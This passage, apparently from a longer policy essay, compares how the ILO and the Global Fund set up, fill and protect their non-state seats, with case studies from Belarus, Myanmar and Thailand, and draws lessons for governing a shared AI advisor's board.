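3. A simple majority of the whole board, which is 11 votes if everyone votes.

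The last step no longer protects each group separately. Ten votes from one group and one from the other are enough to appoint a director, so the donor group and a single implementer could appoint someone whom all three civil society members oppose. The board approved these steps in 2017, before that year's selection, so that nobody would choose a procedure to suit a candidate. Someone designing an advisor's board would face the same problem, because it is hard to give each group a strong veto and still ensure that a post gets filled.

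### Why it matters that companies and foundations count as donors

The bylaws list five seats, a quarter of the board, under "civil society and the private sector". The two NGO members and the member representing affected communities vote with the developing countries, while the company and foundation members vote with the donors.

The five non-state members are split three and two between the two voting groups, so they can't block a motion by themselves when everyone attends, even if they all agree. They need one developing-country member or two donors to join them. If all five were in one group of ten, they could block any motion with a vote to spare, so counting only the non-state seats would overstate their power.

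The split also helps civil society, because companies can't dilute the NGO vote. If the drug makers on the private-sector delegation wanted something that patients opposed, they would have to win support for it in the donor group, and patients would still vote on it in the other group. On an advisor's board, AI companies might reasonably ask for a seat as "stakeholders". If they shared a voting group with patients or trade unions, they could take votes that those groups might need for a veto.

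Foundations give money, so treating them as donors is easy to justify. The case for the company seat is weaker if its holder also sells what the Fund buys. Private-sector commitments reached a record $1.34 billion in the latest round, a little over a tenth of the $12.64 billion then pledged, according to the Global Fund's *Meeting Report 54th Board Meeting* (2026). The company and foundation seats hold a fifth of the donor group's votes. But the Fund doesn't allocate votes in proportion to money, and the group's other eight members can outvote both seats if they vote together.

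### The people behind each seat

A typical board meeting involves 20 to 30 documents and presentations, according to GFAN (2025), a network of groups that campaign for the Fund. One person can't read all of it, so each member has an alternate, a wider delegation, and a focal point who passes information between the board and the constituency.

The Global Fund's (2011) operating procedures, since amended, normally limited each delegation to ten people, with no more than five in the room. Only one delegate could speak on each agenda item. That delegate could speak in place of the board member, but only the member or alternate could vote. The Fund paid for three people from each implementer constituency to attend, which must have mattered more to a network of patients than to a health ministry. It also held meetings only in countries without travel restrictions on people with HIV, because some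 board members might otherwise have been refused entry.

Language was another obstacle. Interpreters covered all six UN languages during meetings, but the board's papers were in English and were translated only as the budget allowed.

The three civil society delegations prepare separately and together, first online and then in person in the days before a meeting. GFAN says they sometimes agree to pursue an issue jointly. They then meet donors, implementing governments, foundations and companies to seek support. Delegations also circulate short position statements, so that everyone knows about disagreements in advance. Some disputes end at this stage, and in other cases the delegations agree on an amendment before the meeting starts.

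The three delegations presumably look for their fourth vote in these talks. The talks are also why vote counts matter on a board that prefers consensus, since a delegation that could help block a motion is worth talking to beforehand. In 2025 civil society members also sat on all three board committees, which prepare decisions, and someone from the French AIDS charity Sidaction was part of France's delegation.

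All this costs money, which is now short. In 2026 the group that coordinates the board's work set limits on delegation size, then adjusted them after constituencies responded, according to the Global Fund's *Report of the Coordinating Group & the Board Leadership* (2026). At the July meeting many constituencies warned against cutting delegations, or moving more work outside formal meetings, without first checking the effect on constituencies with fewer resources. The Developing Country NGO Delegation, which reported the warning, has an obvious interest in it, but the concern is plausible. A finance ministry can brief its delegate from home, but a member without that support who loses advisers will be less informed when voting.

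### How the Fund compares with the ILO

| | ILO Governing Body | Global Fund board |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A treaty | A Swiss foundation's bylaws |
| Voting seats | 56 | 20 |
| Non-state seats | 28: 14 for employers, 14 for workers | 5: three for civil society, one for companies, one for foundations |
| How the board counts votes | All together, with more than half needed | In two groups, with two-thirds needed in each |
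| Can united governments win alone? | No, they are one vote short | Yes, but only just among implementers |
| Smallest coalition that includes a non-state group and can block, if everyone votes | All 14 workers or employers, plus 14 other members | Three civil society members plus one developing-country member |

Civil society has only three of the 20 votes on the Fund's board, which would give it almost no power if the board counted all votes together and needed a simple majority. But the board counts each voting group separately and requires two-thirds of each, so those three votes are most of what is needed to block a decision. For an AI advisor's board, the number of non-state seats may therefore matter less than which governments share their voting group.

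The Global Fund also provides evidence missing from the ILO's record that governments have accepted non-state votes on decisions that take effect at once. Governments at the ILO can decline to ratify a treaty they voted against, but a country can't opt out of a Global Fund decision that gives its share of the money to someone else.

Donors can still pledge less in the next round. In February 2026, several constituencies raised concerns about cuts by major donors. A country that hosted a shared advisor's computers might not have to wait, since it could try to cut off the other members' access the same day.

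## Who chooses the people who fill these seats?

A vote for workers or patients changes little if a government can hand it to a loyal supporter. The ILO and the Global Fund fill their non-state seats in three ways, which leave governments very different amounts of influence:

| Seat | Who chooses | How a government could influence the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Employer or worker delegate at the International Labour Conference | The delegate's own government, in agreement with the country's most representative organisations | By choosing among rival organisations, or by leaving the seat empty |
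| Employer or worker member of the ILO's Governing Body | The employer or worker delegates of all countries, in an election | Only through the one delegate it named to that group |
| Civil society or communities member of the Global Fund's board | The constituency, by its own rules | It has no formal part |

### The Dutch workers' delegate

The ILO Constitution requires a government to agree on its employer and worker delegates with the "most representative" organisations, but doesn't define that term. This is awkward for a country with several union federations and only one worker delegate, as the Netherlands found almost immediately.

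In 1919 the Dutch labour minister invited five union organisations to agree on a delegate for the first session of the International Labour Conference. The least important of them declined. Three others agreed on a joint candidate, but the largest, the Netherlands Confederation of Trades Unions, thought it had the right to choose. The confederation provided the delegate for the first two sessions. In 1921 the minister chose the candidate of the other three instead, and the confederation protested.

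The Conference let the new delegate take the seat but asked for a legal opinion. The request led to the first advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, on 31 July 1922 (International Court of Justice, *Series B*). Two international union federations spoke at the hearing, alongside the British and Dutch governments and the ILO's office.

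The Court sided with the Dutch government. It assumed for the sake of argument that the confederation was the single most representative organisation, since it had the most members. But the treaty referred to organisations in the plural, and the other three together had more members than the confederation. The judges found no fixed test of what makes an organisation representative, so each government has to decide based on its country's circumstances. They thought agreement with every major organisation would be ideal but extremely hard for governments to reach. A government only had to do its best to get the agreement that would best represent the country's workers.

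Albert Thomas, the ILO's first Director, drew firmer conclusions in a report to the next Conference. He said governments had to consult all of the most representative organisations and try to bring them to an agreement. He also read the opinion as confirming that this was a binding obligation between governments, not only a moral one.

The opinion stops the largest federation from holding the seat permanently, which is fair to workers in smaller ones. It also lets a government bypass the largest federation. If that federation has 45% of a country's organised workers and three others friendlier to the government share the rest, the government can make its agreement with those three.

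### Disputes in India, Malaysia and the United States

India's rival union federations disagree about which of them is the largest. The workers' delegate in both 2024 and 2025 came from Bharatiya Mazdoor Sangh (BMS), a federation from the same Hindu nationalist movement as the governing party. In 2024 the delegate was BMS's general secretary, and his advisers were three BMS colleagues and six people from other unions, according to BMS (2024). In 2025 the delegate was its organising secretary, B. Surendran (BMS, *The 113th ILC has begun in Geneva*, 2025). Surendran told the next Conference that BMS was the country's largest national union centre (Organiser, 2026).

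*Solidarity with the Indian Workers' Struggle Against the Anti-Labour Policies* (2022), a resolution by the regional union body ITUC-Asia Pacific, applies that description to the Indian National Trade Union Congress (INTUC). It condemns the Indian government for barring INTUC from bodies in which governments, employers and workers sit together, including the ILO. INTUC is a member of ITUC-Asia Pacific, so both claims come from interested parties. The 1922 opinion would probably allow the government to choose BMS over INTUC if enough other unions agreed. Refusing to consult INTUC at all would be harder to defend on Thomas's reading.

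In 2025 the Malaysian Trades Union Congress (MTUC) complained that it had been left out of Malaysia's delegation to the International Labour Conference for the first time. It counted 40 government officials and eight employer representatives in the delegation, but no one from the MTUC, according to Newswav's *MTUC claims it was excluded from ILC Conference, former sec-gen clarifies*. The human resources ministry answered that the MTUC had no legitimate leadership to send. A court had ordered the MTUC in February to elect new leaders within 90 days, but the election was delayed until August and the Conference met in June, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt denies blocking MTUC from ILC participation, cites internal dispute* (2025). The special committee running the election did put names forward, but the ministry said that the committee had no power to do so and that several MTUC affiliates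 had objected, according to The Sun's *No worker representation in ILC due to MTUC not having official leadership*.

The ministry's account is plausible, but the 1922 standard requires a best effort, and a government in that position could at least ask the affiliates or other unions to agree on a delegate. If Malaysia named no worker delegate, its employer delegate couldn't vote either.

The United States faced a similar complaint over the 2025 Conference. In CTB's *Solidarity Statement with U.S. Workers* (2025), six Brazilian union centres accused the Trump administration of keeping long-established American unions out of the country's workers' delegation. They called the exclusion a "flagrant violation of trade union freedom and autonomy". Brazil's government also has to choose among unions, because the country has at least those six centres but only one worker delegate.

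### The Credentials Committee

Complaints about delegates go to the Credentials Committee, whose government, employer and worker members meet in private. The ILO's *International Labour Conference Guide* (2025) gives it several kinds of complaint to consider:

- an objection to the credentials of any delegate or adviser
- an objection that a government has not named an employer or worker delegate at all
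- a complaint that a government has not paid its delegation's expenses
- a complaint that someone has prevented a delegate or adviser from attending.

The complaints about money and travel matter because a government can formally accept a union's choice and then refuse to pay for the flight. An organization can object without having a place in the delegation, as the Dutch confederation and the MTUC both did when they were left out.

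By long-standing procedure, if all three committee members find an objection unfounded, the Conference notes their report without voting. If any member recommends refusing a delegate, the Conference votes on it, so the worker member can force a vote alone. Winning that vote is much harder because refusal requires a two-thirds majority. If everyone votes and every employer and worker delegate favors refusal, they still need 125 government delegates to vote against another government's choice.

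Objections are common but rarely lead to expulsion. At the 1949 session, when the ILO had only 61 members, the committee considered objections to the workers' representatives of at least seven countries, including India, Ireland and South Africa. Short of expulsion, the committee can criticise a government in its report to the full Conference. The Conference can also ask for a further report on how a government chooses or pays for its delegation, and the committee then monitors the case. This puts some pressure on a government that cares about its reputation, but it doesn't give an excluded union a vote at that year's session.

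In the Dutch case, the contested delegate sat through the session, and the legal question was not answered until the following summer. An AI advisor's board could not safely seat a contested member before settling the challenge, because that member might cast the deciding vote to release an answer, and nobody could take the answer back if the board later found the appointment improper.

### Elections to the Governing Body

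Governments have much less influence over who fills the 14 employer and 14 worker seats on the Governing Body, because each group's delegates elect their own members. A government that picks a loyal union leader as its worker delegate gains one vote among as many as 187, and it can't veto the result. The Constitution also doesn't require those elected to be Conference delegates, so a union leader whose government didn't send them to the Conference could still win a seat on the more powerful Governing Body.

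The protection is indirect, because governments name the voters. To control a majority of a full workers' group, friendly governments would have to send 94 loyal delegates. That would be hard to coordinate, but it would become easier if more governments picked compliant unions for reasons of their own. Delegates from countries that have lost their vote over unpaid contributions can't take part in these elections either.

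This system leaves many workers distant from their representatives. Even if each of the 14 workers comes from a different country, at least 173 countries have no worker of their own on the Governing Body. A cleaner in Laos can't vote for any of the 14 and has probably never heard of them. The cleaner is connected to the Governing Body through a national union, a delegate whom the government named, and an election in Geneva.

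For an advisor's board, this election method is still the ILO method that best keeps governments from picking their own critics. It works because the ILO has a large assembly whose members can vote. A board of 20 or 50 people without an assembly would first have to decide who could vote.

### A call for volunteers at the Global Fund

The Global Fund has no such assembly, and each constituency selects its own people. A call for members that the Global Fund Advocates Network published in November 2014 shows how one of them did it. The Developing Country NGO Delegation was looking for people to serve from 2015 to 2017. Applicants had to come from a developing country and live in one. They also needed:

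- membership of an NGO, community group, faith-based group or network
- at least five years of front-line NGO work on one or more of the three diseases
- a recommendation from their own organisation and references from two others in their region
- good written and spoken English.

The delegation wanted a mix of regions, genders and ages, and people who knew about malaria and tuberculosis. It also wanted young people, defined as 25 or under, but they would have needed to start front-line work by about age 20 to qualify. The call was open for two weeks and was then extended by a week.

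Members were volunteers, and their organisations had to let them spend up to a quarter of their time on the delegation, or as much as six months of work over a two-year term. A large NGO can spare someone for that long, but a self-help group of people recovering from tuberculosis probably can't. The group also may not know two other organisations willing to vouch for it.

The call didn't name the people who would choose among the applicants. It invited NGOs at large to apply but didn't offer them a vote. It described the delegation as "democratically led" by a board member, an alternate, a treasurer and a communications officer, but this referred to how members worked together after joining.

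It also set no rule on conflicts of interest, although the delegation's stated purpose was to bring in the views of recipient countries and of organisations that run programmes. That purpose makes some conflict unavoidable, because people who know how a grant works in practice often work for a group that receives one. Companies have a similar problem. The participant list for the Global Fund's April 2024 board meeting shows ten people in the private-sector delegation, seven of them from makers of drugs, medical tests or mosquito nets. The chair of the board's ethics and governance committee came from the drug maker Merck.

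The same list suggests that joining a delegation is the most important step. The three organisations whose staff now hold the civil society and communities votes each had someone in the same delegation in 2024, one as an alternate and the others as ordinary delegates. Promotion from within makes sense for a job that takes years to learn, but it also means that whoever screens the volunteers largely decides who will be in line for the vote.

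Governments can't block any of this, which is the method's big advantage over the ILO Conference. But a union that loses its place at the Conference can complain to a public committee, and the call mentioned nothing comparable for an NGO that the delegation turned down.

### Workers whom the unions don't count

About 2.1 billion people will work informally in 2026, according to the latest ILO estimate, reported by UN News (2026). They include street traders, casual labourers and many farm workers, and they have limited access to social protection, rights at work and job security, according to an ILO release on eTrade for all. UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* puts their share of the world's workers at 57.8% in 2024, up slightly since 2015. The ILO guide describes a gradual decline, from 62% in 2004 to 58% in 2024. Both can be true if most of the fall came in the first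 decade.

The test of who is "most representative" overlooks these workers because it compares organisations. In 1922 the Court was satisfied that the three Dutch unions together had a majority of the country's *organised* workers, a calculation that left out anyone who belonged to no union. This flaw is more serious in a poor country today than it was in the Netherlands then. Informal work accounts for 13% of workers in high-income countries and nearly 90% in low-income ones. A federation that had signed up every formal worker in a typical low-income country would easily be the most representative organisation there, while covering only about a tenth of the workforce.

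Informal workers are hard to organise. Many have no employer to bargain with, and someone who sells fruit at a roadside can't easily pay regular dues or give up a day for a meeting. In some countries, self-employed people can't legally join a union. The employers' seat has the same gap, since up to 80% of enterprises are informal, and the owner of an unregistered repair shop is unlikely to belong to a national employers' federation.

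Unions often speak for people who aren't members. In 2015 the ILO adopted a Recommendation on moving workers out of informality, and in 2025 it held a general discussion of the subject. But formal and informal workers sometimes compete for the same jobs, and a union leader who has to choose between them answers to the ones who pay dues. The ILO has a precedent for requiring someone with direct experience. Its Constitution provides that at least one adviser should be a woman when the Conference considers questions that specially affect women, but it has no similar rule for informal workers.

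### How domestic workers got into the room

Domestic workers got around the problem in the campaign for Convention No. 189, the treaty on decent work for domestic workers that the Conference adopted in June 2011. Cleaners, nannies and carers usually work alone in private homes, where union organisers seldom reach them. In the late 2000s, domestic workers' groups from several countries formed an international network, with help from the global federation of food and hotel workers' unions and from WIEGO, a research and advocacy network on informal work.

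The groups then pressed the unions in their countries for places in the workers' delegations. Some of their members won places, and others came to Geneva as observers and lobbied delegates between sittings. The established unions still controlled the workers' votes, so the campaign depended on persuading them to treat domestic work as their concern. The network became a federation in its own right in 2013.

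So the ILO's method doesn't shut informal workers out completely. But domestic workers needed outside money and sympathetic unions, and the Governing Body first had to put their subject on the agenda. They are also a small part of the informal workforce. Global Issues' *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds* (2026) reports an ILO estimate that 66.5 million of them worked informally in 2025, about 3% of all informal workers. Taking part in the ILO's process helped domestic workers win a treaty, but 14 years later more than four-fifths of them still worked informally, without formal job protections.

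### Who speaks for people with malaria?

The membership test doesn't apply to the Global Fund's communities seat, because that seat is reserved for people affected by the three diseases. But the delegations for that seat and the two NGO seats are mostly professionals. The April 2024 list has 24 people in the three delegations. Eighteen gave an NGO, foundation or network as their organisation, and one gave a university. Three were the delegations' own coordinators. The other two entries don't identify an organisation, and nobody is listed simply as a patient.

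At least three-quarters of the delegates came from organised civil society. The Global Fund lists organisations but not their funders, so the share that depends on foreign money is unknown. It is probably high, because the list includes international bodies such as Frontline AIDS and the Elizabeth Glaser Pediatric AIDS Foundation.

But someone with a professional post isn't necessarily an outsider. INPUD, which also had a delegate, is a network of people who use drugs, and someone can live with HIV and be paid to speak about it. People from NGOs also served outside the civil society seats. The German government's delegation included one, and the board member for Eastern Europe and Central Asia was another.

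The more serious gap may be between the diseases. Six of the 18 organisations have HIV or AIDS in their names, and none has tuberculosis or malaria. Names are a rough guide, since many of these groups work on more than one disease, but the 2014 call also specifically sought malaria and tuberculosis expertise for the delegation. The likely reason for the gap is that HIV lasts for life and people with it built a political movement early on, whereas a bout of malaria is usually over in weeks and most of those it kills are small children.

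People have to form a group before they can choose their own representatives. Some people affected by an AI advisor would find forming one even harder than malaria patients do. A trader who loses money because a rival got to consult the advisor first, or a patient whose hospital never saw the advisor's answer, might not know that the advisor was involved.

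## Can the seats speak for people silenced by their own government?

People can also lose a group they already had if their government bans it. A non-state seat ought to help them most, since the government that votes in their name is the one silencing them. The ILO faced this problem in Belarus, which jailed a union leader who sat on the Governing Body, and in Myanmar, where a coup led to two rival delegations. At the Global Fund, the problem affects people who use drugs and others whose conduct is a crime in many countries.

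### A Governing Body member in prison

Most union members in Belarus belong to the Federation of Trade Unions of Belarus (FPB), which works closely with the state and claims about 4 million members. The much smaller independent unions had their own umbrella body, the Belarusian Congress of Democratic Trade Unions (BKDP). Members of both groups joined strike committees during the mass protests that followed the disputed 2020 presidential election. On 19 April 2022 the authorities arrested a group of union leaders, including the BKDP's chair, Aliaksandr Yarashuk. The Supreme Court dissolved the BKDP and its member unions that year. In December a court sentenced Yarashuk to four years in prison for disrupting public order and harming national security.

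Yarashuk was already a member of the ILO's Governing Body. ISHR's *Mr. Yarashuk*, an entry in a database of reprisals against people who cooperate with the UN, reports that the workers' spokesperson told the Governing Body in October 2022 that prosecutors had charged Yarashuk for opposing violations of union rights and sending information to the ILO. The government said that lawful union work had never been grounds for prosecution in Belarus. The UN Secretary-General has since included the case in three yearly reports on reprisals.

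The seat didn't keep Yarashuk out of prison, and his dealings with the ILO may have helped put him there. International attention didn't improve his treatment either. In September 2023 the ILO's Director-General expressed deep concern about his situation, and two months later the authorities moved him to another prison under a stricter regime.

In June 2024, the worker delegates at the International Labour Conference re-elected Yarashuk to the Governing Body by secret ballot. *Political prisoner Aliaksandr Yarashuk elected to ILO Governing Body* (2024), published by Salidarnast, an organisation that works with the banned unions in exile, describes him as a substitute member. He was therefore not one of the 14 workers with a regular vote, and because he was in prison, he could not have stood in for one.

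The Belarusian government had abolished the BKDP, but the election still kept the BKDP's chair in a place at the ILO, which the government had tried to prevent. Belarus could influence at most one of the ballots.

### Release without a passport

By then the ILO had also used its strongest measure against Belarus. Article 33 of its Constitution lets the Governing Body propose action to the Conference when a member ignores the recommendations of a Commission of Inquiry, the ILO's highest level of investigation. A commission made recommendations to Belarus in 2004, and in 2023 the Conference called on governments, employers and unions to review their relations with the country. The ILO can't impose a fine or force anyone to cut ties, so the effect depends on what its members do.

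Belarus released Yarashuk on 11 September 2025 and forcibly took him to Lithuania, according to Reform.news' *ILO Demands That Belarusian Authorities Return Passports to Former Political Prisoners*. The United States probably did more than the ILO to free him, since his release was part of a deal in which it lifted sanctions on the Belarusian state airline. The ILO had called for his release for years. It had also appointed a special envoy, the Brazilian lawyer Lelio Bentes Corrêa, whose tasks included visiting the prisoners and helping to free them, but Belarus refused to deal with him.

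The authorities stopped Yarashuk's pension and kept his passport, so he couldn't travel to Geneva for the Governing Body's session that November. He addressed it online, as an elected member, and described his release as another form of repression, according to Salidarnast's *Now authorities accuse ILO itself* (2025). The Governing Body then urged Belarus to return the passport, restore the pension and let independent doctors visit the union members still in prison. Forty members voted in favour, nine abstained, and only Russia and China voted against. Belarus's ambassador demanded a second vote, which produced the same result.

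Both the employers' group and the workers' group supported the decision. If all 28 of their members voted for it, then only 12 of the 28 governments did, while nine abstained and five did not vote. Governments voting alone might still have passed the text, but with fewer than half of them in favour, and the employer and worker votes turned that into a large majority.

In March 2026, Yarashuk again addressed the Governing Body, which voted 40 to 2, with 8 abstentions, to repeat its demands, according to Salidarnast's *The ILO Governing Body calls on Belarus to cooperate*. The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) gives Belarus until 21 September to report concrete steps. That June, Yarashuk was in Geneva for the Conference and joined a demonstration outside the UN's headquarters there, but Belarus still had his passport.

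The number of union members in prison has fallen, but it is hard to credit the ILO with this. Salidarnast counted 27 in June 2025 and 20 that November, and the ILO's envoy counted at least 19 in June 2026. Other prisoners were also freed in the same period, and the police made new arrests. Bart (2026) reported in *Belarusian trade union representatives discuss implementation of ILO Article 33 in Oslo*, at the start of November 2026, that there had been no fundamental changes inside Belarus.

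Speaking out has also put other people at risk. The ILO's *Follow-up to the resolution concerning the measures recommended by the Governing Body* (2025) summarises a letter in which the BKDP said it had left out at least seven cases of persecution because describing them could endanger lives. The letter also said that officials had gone five times to the home of the acting chair's 75-year-old mother, and that Leonid Soudalenko, a labour lawyer in exile, had been sentenced in his absence to five years.

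### The federation that speaks for Belarusian workers

While the BKDP's chair sat on the Governing Body, the FPB continued to attend the Conference as the representative of Belarusian workers. Its chair, Yury Senko, spoke in the June 2026 plenary. A Belarusian state newspaper summarized his speech in the headline *Belarus has already achieved a number of global goals* (Khilko, 2026), which adds that the ILO is still only urging the rest of the world to reach them.

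The next day a Conference committee held a special sitting on Belarus. Salidarnast's *Prisons, the FPB and the sham ‘social dialogue’ were once again discussed* is a hostile account, but its description of the government's position matches earlier ILO documents. A deputy labour minister called the use of article 33 "the most unjust and erroneous decision in the history of the ILO". He said the jailed union leaders were ordinary criminals, the 2020 protests were part of a foreign plot to change the government, and the BKDP was a political group in exile. Senko and the Belarusian employers' representative supported the government, pointing to the FPB's 4 million members, tens of thousands of collective agreements and very low unemployment.

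The argument about numbers has some force. The Permanent Court's 1922 opinion on the Dutch workers' delegate treated membership as an important sign of how representative a union is, and the FPB would have the most members by any count. But the Dutch workers could choose between federations. Worker delegates from other countries replied that collective agreements don't show that workers are free if the state has destroyed every independent union. A Danish delegate asked, in effect, why the government wouldn't let the ILO's envoy check the facts if it was so sure of them.

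Much of the evidence against the FPB comes from its rivals. The BKDP says that FPB leaders toured workplaces urging people to vote for President Lukashenko. A speaker from the Polish union Solidarność said that the Belarusian workers' delegation had included a former security officer whom the authorities later put in charge of ideology at a chemical plant. But the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association also found that the FPB depended strongly on the authorities and was under increasing state control, as the European Union noted at the sitting.

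In June 2025, the Conference's standards committee expressed serious doubts about the FPB's independence. Belarus forced a vote on the committee's conclusions, with Russian and Chinese support, and lost by 2,544 weighted votes to 72, according to Charter 97's *Lukashenko's Henchmen Lost In Geneva With A Crushing Score*. The FPB was back a year later, and *Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026), from IndustriALL, the global federation of industrial unions, reports questions in the Credentials Committee about the legitimacy of the Belarusian delegation.

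A successful challenge would empty the seat and take away the Belarusian employer's vote too, but it would not give the seat to the BKDP. Until then, a state-controlled union is more useful to a government than an extra vote, because it lets officials present their own view as that of the country's workers. Salidarnast's *Why Trade Union Federation of Belarus craves international recognition?* (2025) argues that this is why the authorities want the FPB to replace the independent unions at the ILO.

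### Two delegations from Myanmar, and an empty seat

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. Ousted elected lawmakers then formed a rival government, the National Unity Government (NUG). Both governments named delegations to that year's International Labour Conference. Myanmar Now's *ILO deliberation on who represents Myanmar a chance for UN* reported that the NUG's delegation included an independent employer and the Confederation of Trade Unions of Myanmar (CTUM). Local sources believed that no union based in Myanmar had endorsed the army's delegation. The army had issued arrest warrants for nearly 30 union leaders, including the CTUM's president, Maung Maung.

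When two authorities name competing delegations, neither can take part until the Credentials Committee decides between them. In June 2021 the ILO accredited neither of Myanmar's delegations and deferred to the UN General Assembly, according to SAC-M's *Myanmar's representation in the United Nations* (2021), a briefing by independent experts who support the opposition to military rule. The CTUM had a far better claim to speak for workers than anyone in the army's delegation, but governments appoint the delegates, so the ILO would have had to recognise a government before it could give a union the workers' seat.

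The General Assembly didn't settle the question. In December 2021 it put off its decision, which left the existing ambassador in place, as UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats* explained. The ambassador had sided with the NUG, but the Assembly gave other bodies no explicit guidance. Just Security's *The people of Myanmar need to be heard* describes how differently they acted in 2021 and early 2022:

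| Body | Who represented Myanmar |
|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | The ambassador from before the coup, who spoke for the NUG |
| UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency | An ambassador whom the NUG endorsed |
| ILO and World Health Organization assemblies | Nobody |
| UN Human Rights Council | A representative of the army at first, then nobody |
| International Court of Justice | The army |

In June 2022, the ILO again accredited nobody from Myanmar. The IUF, the global federation of food and hotel workers' unions, described this as a rejection of the military's credentials. The refusal did reject them, but it also kept out everyone else from the country. The ILO had not invited Myanmar to any of its meetings since the 2021 decision.

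Supporters of the opposition disagreed about whether an empty seat was a victory. Maung Maung told Myanmar Now that "the people win" because the army would lose standing abroad and investors would leave. Just Security's article argued that exclusion was legally defensible but denied the Burmese people a voice when they most needed one. It called for the UN to seat the NUG, as it had seated other deposed governments that no longer controlled their territory.

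Maung Maung's view seems more convincing for the ILO than for some other bodies. The workers lost one vote among hundreds, and the army lost its chance to present compliant unions as labour's representatives. Later in 2021 the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, cited the ILO's decision among other precedents when it declined to accredit a delegate from Myanmar. On a board of 20 that controlled an AI advisor, an empty seat could do people more harm, especially if access to the system depended on membership.

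### What the exiled unions achieved without a vote

Losing the seat didn't silence the exiled unions, because workers' groups and sympathetic governments kept Myanmar on the agenda. On 19 June 2021, the Conference adopted an emergency resolution calling for the return of civilian rule. In March 2022, the Governing Body set up a Commission of Inquiry into forced labour and the suppression of unions. The army's labour ministry objected that the decision was based on politicised and unfounded allegations, according to Myanmar Digital Newspaper's *Myanmar strongly objects to sweeping and unfounded accusations*. The NUG's government, employer and worker representatives kept meeting as a delegation in exile. In September 2024, they wrote to the ILO's Director-General about a report they were preparing for the Governing Body.

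Maung Maung addressed the June 2025 Conference in a recorded statement on behalf of Myanmar's workers, an alliance of unions and the NUG's delegation, none of whom had a vote there. At the same session the Conference invoked article 33 against Myanmar by consensus. ITUC-Asia Pacific's *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025) points out that the resolution targets the military authorities, not the country or its people. The resolution asks governments, employers and unions to make sure their dealings don't help the army's abuses. According to Newswav's *Myanmar junta rejects UN labour resolution as politically driven*, they should review, among other things, supplies of military equipment and jet fuel and transfers of money to the authorities.

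The EU's *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026) welcomed the October 2025 release of three prominent labour activists, one of whom the Commission of Inquiry had specifically asked the army to free. Nine more were freed in February 2026. Because the commission had made a specific request, this is better evidence of influence than the Belarusian releases, but it doesn't prove that the ILO caused them. The army may have wanted to look more lenient around the elections it held in December and January.

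On 6 June 2026, union representatives from Myanmar spoke at a Conference committee's special sitting on the country. The army had no accredited delegation and did not respond, although Russia and some other governments objected to the proceedings. At the sitting on Belarus the same day, by contrast, the government had its own worker and employer representatives to support it. According to IndustriALL (2026), its general secretary warned the Myanmar sitting that military-backed organisations were falsely claiming to represent its member union there. Those organisations could not make this claim from a seat at the Conference because Myanmar had no accredited government to appoint them.

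What members did after condemning the army is a harder test. IndustriALL complained that the European Union still gave Myanmar's exports preferential access to its market, although the army profits from the foreign currency they earn. More than half of Myanmar's clothing exports go to the EU. In its statement to the sitting, the EU reaffirmed its commitment to the article 33 resolution but didn't mention trade preferences. It may have good reasons for keeping them, since about 450,000 people work in Myanmar's clothing factories for less than $100 a month, and many could lose their jobs if the orders stopped. Exiled unions still want the preferences to end, but they can't easily ask those workers whether they agree.

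The ILO had used article 33 only once before these two cases, against Myanmar's previous military government in 2000, over forced labour. That government accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and a procedure for complaints about forced labour in 2007. The ILO lifted its restrictions in 2012 and 2013, after the army had begun to share power. So the measure may help over a decade or more, when combined with other pressure for change. The ILO can only recommend action, so in October 2026 exiled unionists from Belarus and Myanmar went to Oslo together to ask Norway's government, employers and unions to act.

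### People who use drugs at the Global Fund

Someone who injects drugs is at high risk of HIV and, in most countries, of arrest. A health ministry is unlikely to send that person to Geneva as its representative. The Global Fund's NGO and communities delegations choose their own members, which gives people like this another way to take part. The delegations have included someone from INPUD, the network of people who use drugs. Someone from a trans rights organisation now holds the communities seat, although some governments on the board come from regions where many countries criminalise gay and trans people.

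But these delegates represent a constituency rather than a country, so nobody on the board speaks specifically for drug users in, say, Thailand. If their own government won't help them, those drug users need another way to reach the Fund.

The Fund created one early on. A country normally applies through a national committee on which the government sits with NGOs, donors and people affected by the diseases. The Fund's guidelines for its first rounds also let NGOs apply directly in three situations:

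- the country had no legitimate government
- it was in a conflict, a natural disaster or another emergency
- its government suppressed NGOs or had not formed partnerships with them.

The applicants had to explain why they couldn't go through the national committee.

The Thai Drug Users' Network used this exception in 2003. Thailand's government had begun a "war on drugs" that February, and more than 2,000 people died violently in its first three months. The network and its partners applied for money to prevent HIV among people who inject drugs and care for those who already had it. In October the Fund's board approved about $1.3 million. An established Thai charity, the Raks Thai Foundation, managed the grant.

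The money went to people whom their own government was treating as enemies. The ILO has achieved less in Belarus. But the money didn't change Thailand's drug laws, and the exception didn't protect anyone from the police, because outreach workers with Global Fund grants still had to meet drug users on streets that the government controlled.

The rule on direct applications mattered more to the grant than the votes of NGO members on the board. Two NGO members had votes at the time, and the communities delegation gained its vote only the following year, too late to affect the grant. The rule gave the network a right to apply without first winning a majority for an exception. An advisor's board could adopt a similar rule, so that a banned union or a group of exiled doctors could put a question to the system without their government's permission.

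### When the seats worked

The seats gave silenced people a voice when others in their constituency, rather than their government, chose the speaker. Worker delegates from around the world could elect a prisoner whom the Belarusian government would never have nominated. But those delegates had no say over the Belarusian workers' seat at the Conference, which the FPB kept.

The speakers also needed an organisation that could survive abroad. The BKDP moved to Bremen in Germany, and international union federations publicised its case and that of the Myanmar unions. A factory worker in Belarus who joined a strike committee in 2020 but not a union has no comparable link to Geneva. Yarashuk could take part in November 2025 only because the Governing Body let him speak online, and Maung Maung's speech was a recording. If a board met only in person to protect secrecy, a government could exclude a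 critic by withholding their passport.

Being heard led to practical help mainly where the organisation could provide that help directly. The ILO needs the Belarusian government to release prisoners, whereas the Global Fund could send money to a Thai charity. An AI advisor's board would be more like the Fund, because it could act without a government's cooperation. If a government asked the system which of its citizens were likely to organise a strike, the board could block the answer. But somebody would first have to tell the board how the government might use that answer, and the people who know most about this may have relatives at home whom the police could threaten.

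## Can the seats speak for people whose country is not a member?

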